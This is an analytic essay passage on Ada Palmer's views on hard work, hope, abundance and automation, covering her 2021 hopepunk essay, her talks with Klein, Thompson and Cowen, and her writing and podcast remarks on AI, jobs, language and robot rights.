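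In his review, Hilliard discusses how the peace settlement deals with the future of the Hives, the choice of their leaders, the taboo on gender and the limits on religious speech, but he mentions no reform of the Servicer program or of set-set training. This is only weak evidence that both survive unchanged, since he may have left reforms out. He also describes leaders who negotiate in secret and then announce the results at a press conference, so ordinary Servicers and set-sets probably had little say in any decisions about their work.

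## What Palmer says about work, abundance and automation

When Palmer writes about hard work in her own voice, she usually means the effort of improving a society, most of which is unpaid. She discusses it most fully in *Hopepunk, Optimism, Purity, and Futures of Hard Work*, an essay she published in 2021, in the same month as the last novel. The writer Alexandra Rowland had coined "hopepunk" four years earlier as the opposite of grimdark, a violent and cynical style of fantasy. Palmer uses the word for fiction in which people improve a flawed world through cooperation, compromise and long effort, and are still rebuilding it when the story ends.

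Palmer defines progress as "our name for the group consequences of our collective actions". If that is right, progress won't arrive by itself, and expecting it to gives people a reason not to act. Palmer draws here on the novelist Cory Doctorow. Optimists expect the world to improve whatever anyone does, and pessimists expect it to get worse regardless, so both decide that their own efforts are pointless. In Doctorow's example, an optimist leaves the lifeboats off the Titanic because he thinks the ship can't sink, and a pessimist doesn't bother to swim when it does. A hopeful person treads water because a boat may still come.

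Waiting for a brilliant inventor is another excuse for not acting. Palmer's example is Tony Stark, the hero of the Iron Man films, who invents a limitless source of clean energy that the world starts using at once, without obstruction from an oil lobby or Congress. She argues that people who leave climate change to technologists do just as little about it as people who think it's too late. Wanting to stay morally pure can be an excuse too. The head of her farm co-op in Chicago knew that selling a few avocados and citrus fruits from far away would increase sales of local food, because members would make fewer trips to the grocery store. But he expected many of his most devoted members to attack the co-op for selling out.

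The comparison between waiting and despairing fairly describes the person who waits, but it shouldn't obscure how much inventors can do. In 2026 Palmer told sammatey that renewable energy had become cheaper than any other option and that even capitalism now favored it. "It's going to happen," she said, which sounds a lot like the optimism she had warned against. Her prediction and her warning fit together better if one remembers that solar panels became cheap because people spent decades doing research, securing subsidies and building factories.

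In the 2021 essay, Palmer also takes exhaustion seriously and doesn't scold anyone for it. In the fall of 2020, volunteers for the group VoteForward sent more than 15 million handwritten letters urging people to vote. A year later, the group kept missing targets of around 200,000 letters. Palmer blames the pandemic and the disappointment of winning only part of what people had worked for. Some of the drop must also be because 2020 had a presidential election and 2021 didn't. She sees nothing wrong with sometimes sitting back to watch the Death Star blow up, but she also wants stories about people who are slowed by exhaustion, help one another up and carry on.

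Nobody employed or paid those letter writers. A society could automate every paid job and still need people to write to voters, sit through meetings and repair bad laws. A person could also spend sixty hours a week at a job without improving anything. So Palmer doesn't say in the essay whether people ought to have jobs or how long they should spend at them, and quoting it in defense of the work ethic would be a mistake.

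### Abundance that needs upkeep

In April 2025 Palmer spoke on stage in Chicago with the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, a conversation recorded in Chicago Humanities' *Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson Wonder What You Will Build* (2025). Klein and Thompson had just written *Abundance*, which argues that American liberals should make it much easier to build homes, clean energy and public works. Klein reduced the book to the questions of what we need more of and how we get it. By abundance he therefore means a larger supply of necessary things, and nobody on stage proposed a shorter working week.

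Palmer said that believing in progress and abundance had become a form of protest, because despair is so comfortable. If we're doomed, she said, we can go home and binge-watch something. During COVID, journalists kept asking her, as a historian, whether the pandemic would bring a golden age, as the Black Death supposedly brought the Renaissance. She thought the question expressed a wish that something bad enough would move history forward while everyone sat back. Up close, she said, "all historical changes were actually individual human beings working really, really hard."

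"All" is too strong. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's workers, which changed the labor market without anyone trying to change it. Palmer's claim is more convincing if it is limited to improvement, since a disaster may create an opportunity but people still have to use it.

She also praised "cathedral thinking". The Florentines began their cathedral before anyone knew how to build the dome they planned for it, trusting that some clever Florentine would work it out in time. They built everything they could in the meantime, so the cathedral was ready for its dome when Filippo Brunelleschi solved the problem. Because of that work, the example seems compatible with what she wrote about Tony Stark, even though the Florentines were also counting on a future inventor.

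Palmer doesn't expect abundance to end this kind of effort. "The world doesn't stay saved," she told the audience. People saved it when they defeated fascism, and again when they passed the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, and each time they felt that the hero should get to go home. Klein and Thompson's own argument supports her point. They think some of the environmental laws now get in the way of the solar and wind power that would protect the environment, so a new generation has to revise those laws.

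Her most practical example was about housing. She once joined a call with about a hundred science fiction writers who were advising the XPRIZE Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions, on how to revolutionize housing by 2050. The others proposed smart houses, solar houses and 3D-printed houses. Palmer pointed out that most of the buildings people will live in by 2050 are already standing, so the useful invention would be one that improves old buildings. She had stayed in one such old building in Florence, a house that had belonged to Machiavelli's uncle and now contains 17 apartments. She said it has the worst bathroom in the world, partly because of preservation laws.

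Klein didn't share her attachment to hope. To him, hope feels like forcing yourself to believe in a future you don't believe in, and he prefers curiosity because nobody knows what's coming. Palmer didn't argue, and when she asked for closing thoughts, she invited the two men to leave the audience with curiosity or energy, "or certainly action", if they couldn't offer hope.

### Three days' work in Florence

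Two years earlier, Palmer had described a society that seems to have had a good deal of leisure without automation. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asks her why life in the Renaissance was worse than in the Middle Ages. She says that most kinds of day laborer in Florence, the city's lowest-paid workers, could live on three days' work a week and spent the other days "enjoying themselves and looking at art."

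Palmer is a specialist on Florence, but she made this remark in passing and gave no figures. High wages are plausible, because economic historians generally agree that labor became scarce and expensive in Europe after the Black Death. The leisure is harder to establish, because records of day wages usually don't show how many days a year a laborer found work. Some of his free days may have been days when nobody hired him. Palmer also didn't say whether three days' pay fed one man or a family with children. And a laborer who went to look at art probably had a wife or mother at home who was still cooking, washing and spinning.

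Even if the claim is exactly right, three days' work in Florence took longer than the twenty-hour week that is normal in 2454. If a working day lasted ten hours, three came to thirty hours. The laborers' free time also came with terrible risks. Palmer told Cowen that busier trade spread more diseases between towns, that the death rate for children between two and twelve rose sharply, and that richer kings fought larger wars. People still moved to the cities in large numbers. By her account, Naples emptied during a plague in the 1490s and had more people than before within twenty years.

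The example weakens the idea that people needed machines to have free time. A laborer with few wants and good wages can stop working early in the week. But if wages were high because so many workers had died, Florence is an odd model for abundance. Its laborers had bargaining power because people were scarce, whereas the people of 2454 have cheap food and efficient machines.

Later in the same interview, Palmer said that recent studies of machine sketches, including Brunelleschi's, show that Renaissance engineers had more or less worked out looms for mass production. They could have made cheap cloth in enormous quantities, as factories did in the nineteenth century, but didn't because their customers wanted luxury. A good suit of Florentine brocade with velvet trim cost about as much as a sports car does now, and people wore it to show their rank.

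Turning a sketch into a working mill would also have taken power, a steady supply of thread and buyers for the cloth, so "could have" may be too strong. But the example supports a modest point Palmer had made about AI a month earlier, that an invention can make abundance possible but people still decide what to use it for.

### Rest, and two careers

Palmer has said little directly about her own working habits. She invented the word "voker" and has two demanding careers herself, as a historian and a novelist. She told sammatey that when people ask whether this is overwhelming, she says yes. She added that if she weren't also a historian she would write more novels, "and they would be less good." Her work as a historian slows her writing, and she spends at least five years building each world before she writes about it.

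She also expects less of her readers than her Utopians swear to give. The interviewer admired the Utopians for recognizing how hard it can be to take a break from a cause one cares about, but Palmer didn't respond to that. She talked instead about readers at conventions who wish they could live like Utopians, and said she tells them that wishing it means they already do. That standard makes sense for a reader with a job, a family and a few free evenings a week, though it would hardly satisfy the Hive in the novels, which wants all of a member's labor.

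Palmer admires people who share work equally, but she doesn't think good intentions are enough to make it succeed. In the same interview she described Raków, a Polish town where a radical Protestant community gave up nobility and violence. Its members tried to rotate everyone through farming, pottery, hunting and smithing. This "worked disastrously", she said, because each trade took specialized skill, and they ended up concentrating on pottery. She credits the experiment to the theologian Fausto Sozzini, although he reached Poland about ten years after the town's founding. That doesn't affect the practical lesson, which is that a community that regularly changes everyone's job will do a lot of poor work in crafts that take years to learn.

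### AI and paid work

Palmer has said little in public about machines replacing workers. Her most direct statement is *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023), an essay Microsoft published in a collection about AI in May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. She took no payment for it. She argues that AI continues a series of changes that began with the printing press around 1450. She predicts that people will soon be able to make their own apps, films and games as easily as they now print photographs, and says that this does threaten the livelihoods of app-makers.

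Palmer writes that earlier inventions threatened scribes, quill-makers, typists and professional photographers, who needed safety nets, retraining and new kinds of employment. Other workers adapted, such as accountants, who learned to use spreadsheets that did weeks of their work in seconds, and did more as a result. She expects something similar in law, where a poor client might need one hour of a lawyer's time instead of ten if AI helps compile documents.

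Clients would benefit greatly if every document took a tenth of the time, but they would have to order ten times as many to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Demand would grow, because many people can't afford a lawyer now, but Palmer doesn't estimate by how much. She makes a related argument about art. She observes that some people still earn a living from calligraphy and that word processors have led people to create more overall, but both can be true even if most scribes lose their jobs.

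Palmer mainly argues that the danger comes more from policy than from the technology. She says writers and artists already struggle because copyright mainly serves monopolies, and that most actors already work second jobs. She compares AI to a precious elixir poured into a leaky cup, and concludes that we should fix the cup. This persuasively explains why artists were poor before 2023, but it doesn't show that AI won't make them poorer, since flawed policy does more harm when there is more to lose. Palmer accepts that the harm is real and calls for "safety nets, whether through changing income lines, or copyright practice, or UBI". She mentions UBI (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work) as one possible remedy, but doesn't say how large it should be or whether it should replace wages.

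In her 2023 essay, Palmer describes people using the time that technology saves to do more ambitious work. She notes that college students once had to write with quills, whereas hers submit essays over Wi-Fi, which gives them time to "write more, learn more, do more". She imagines that students in a future Shakespeare class might use AI to film three versions of a scene. This is compatible with her statement in 2016 that technology was making dull labor unnecessary, but she doesn't say in either place that people will or should work less.

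Foresight Institute's *Hope Drop #34*, a newsletter from around January 2025, summarizes a later podcast interview in which Palmer discussed education. According to the summary, she wants schools to prepare people to move from repetitive work to fulfilling, creative roles as automation changes the labor market. She also wants people to keep learning throughout life, and teachers to have better pay and more respect. Basic income comes up again, in a list of resources she recommended. Because the wording is the institute's, the summary is better evidence of the topics she raised than of her exact views. The plan depends on there being enough creative jobs for the people who leave repetitive ones, and the summary gives no reason to expect that.

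In Chicago that April, Klein gave Palmer a chance to say more. He worried that AI would write people's first drafts and summarize their reading, tasks he believed make people smarter. Palmer had little time left before the audience's questions, and she replied by recommending a newsletter of good news and talking about despair.

A year later she raised a similar worry herself in a Guardian essay with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Berkman Klein Center's *AI learns language from skewed sources* (2026) announced the essay that April, and the full text is in Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*. The essay is about language and doesn't discuss jobs. Its main argument is that chatbots learn from writing and scripted speech, and that people who talk to them may start to sound like them. People who get used to giving AI agents instructions may also begin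 to talk "like bosses barking orders" to other people.

One passage by Palmer and Schneier bears on what people lose when a machine does a task for them. They say that students often turn to AI because they have trouble expressing what they think. But writing is often how people find out what they think, so a student who has AI do the writing may never work out the thought. In 2023 Palmer had stressed how much more students could do once tools made writing easier. The two views are compatible, because typing faster saves time but leaves the thinking to the student. Still, the later essay suggests that she wouldn't count every saving of effort as a gain.

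### Robots as tools and as peers

Palmer's longest recent discussion of AI, an episode of the podcast she makes with the journalist Angus Hervey, is mostly about consciousness. In the 2026 transcript, Fix The News' *The Long History of AI*, she says that English-language robot stories from around the Second World War tended to express fear of labor uprisings or slave revolts, so Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics stop robots from harming people. In Japan, Osamu Tezuka had heard of Asimov's "robot laws" but hadn't read the stories, and in his comic *Astro Boy* the phrase came to mean laws that give robots citizenship and the vote.

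Hervey mentioned robots that fold laundry and pack boxes in Amazon's warehouses, and asked whether people were about to create a living being. Palmer answered the question about life but didn't mention the workers who used to pack the boxes. She distinguished machines we treat as tools or pets from machines we might have to recognize as our equals. She is happy for surgical robots and rice-planting robots to work for us, because nobody needs to worry about what they feel. She said a society that enslaved robots with minds like ours would disturb modern readers, as the slavery in Thomas More's *Utopia* does.

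Palmer didn't apply this to the economy, but it would limit how much work people could hand over to machines. If a robot needed a mind like ours to do some job, making it do that job without pay or a choice would be slavery, however much leisure it gave everyone else. She is also suspicious of some of those who now argue for AI rights. She has met sincere campaigners, but she warns that a company could use AI rights to avoid liability by treating its product as responsible for the harm it causes.

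Asked what she would change in Terra Ignota, Palmer said she had underestimated how quickly people would announce that each new program was a true artificial intelligence. She thinks they do this out of disappointment, because they grew up on science fiction that promised moon bases and robot butlers by 2000 and want at least one of the promises to come true. She thinks they should test carefully whether a chatbot is a new kind of mind or just "a machine that's really good at making persuasive sentences". That caution makes sense when deciding whether to give a program rights, but it offers little reassurance to people worried about their jobs, because a program can take over paid work without having a mind.
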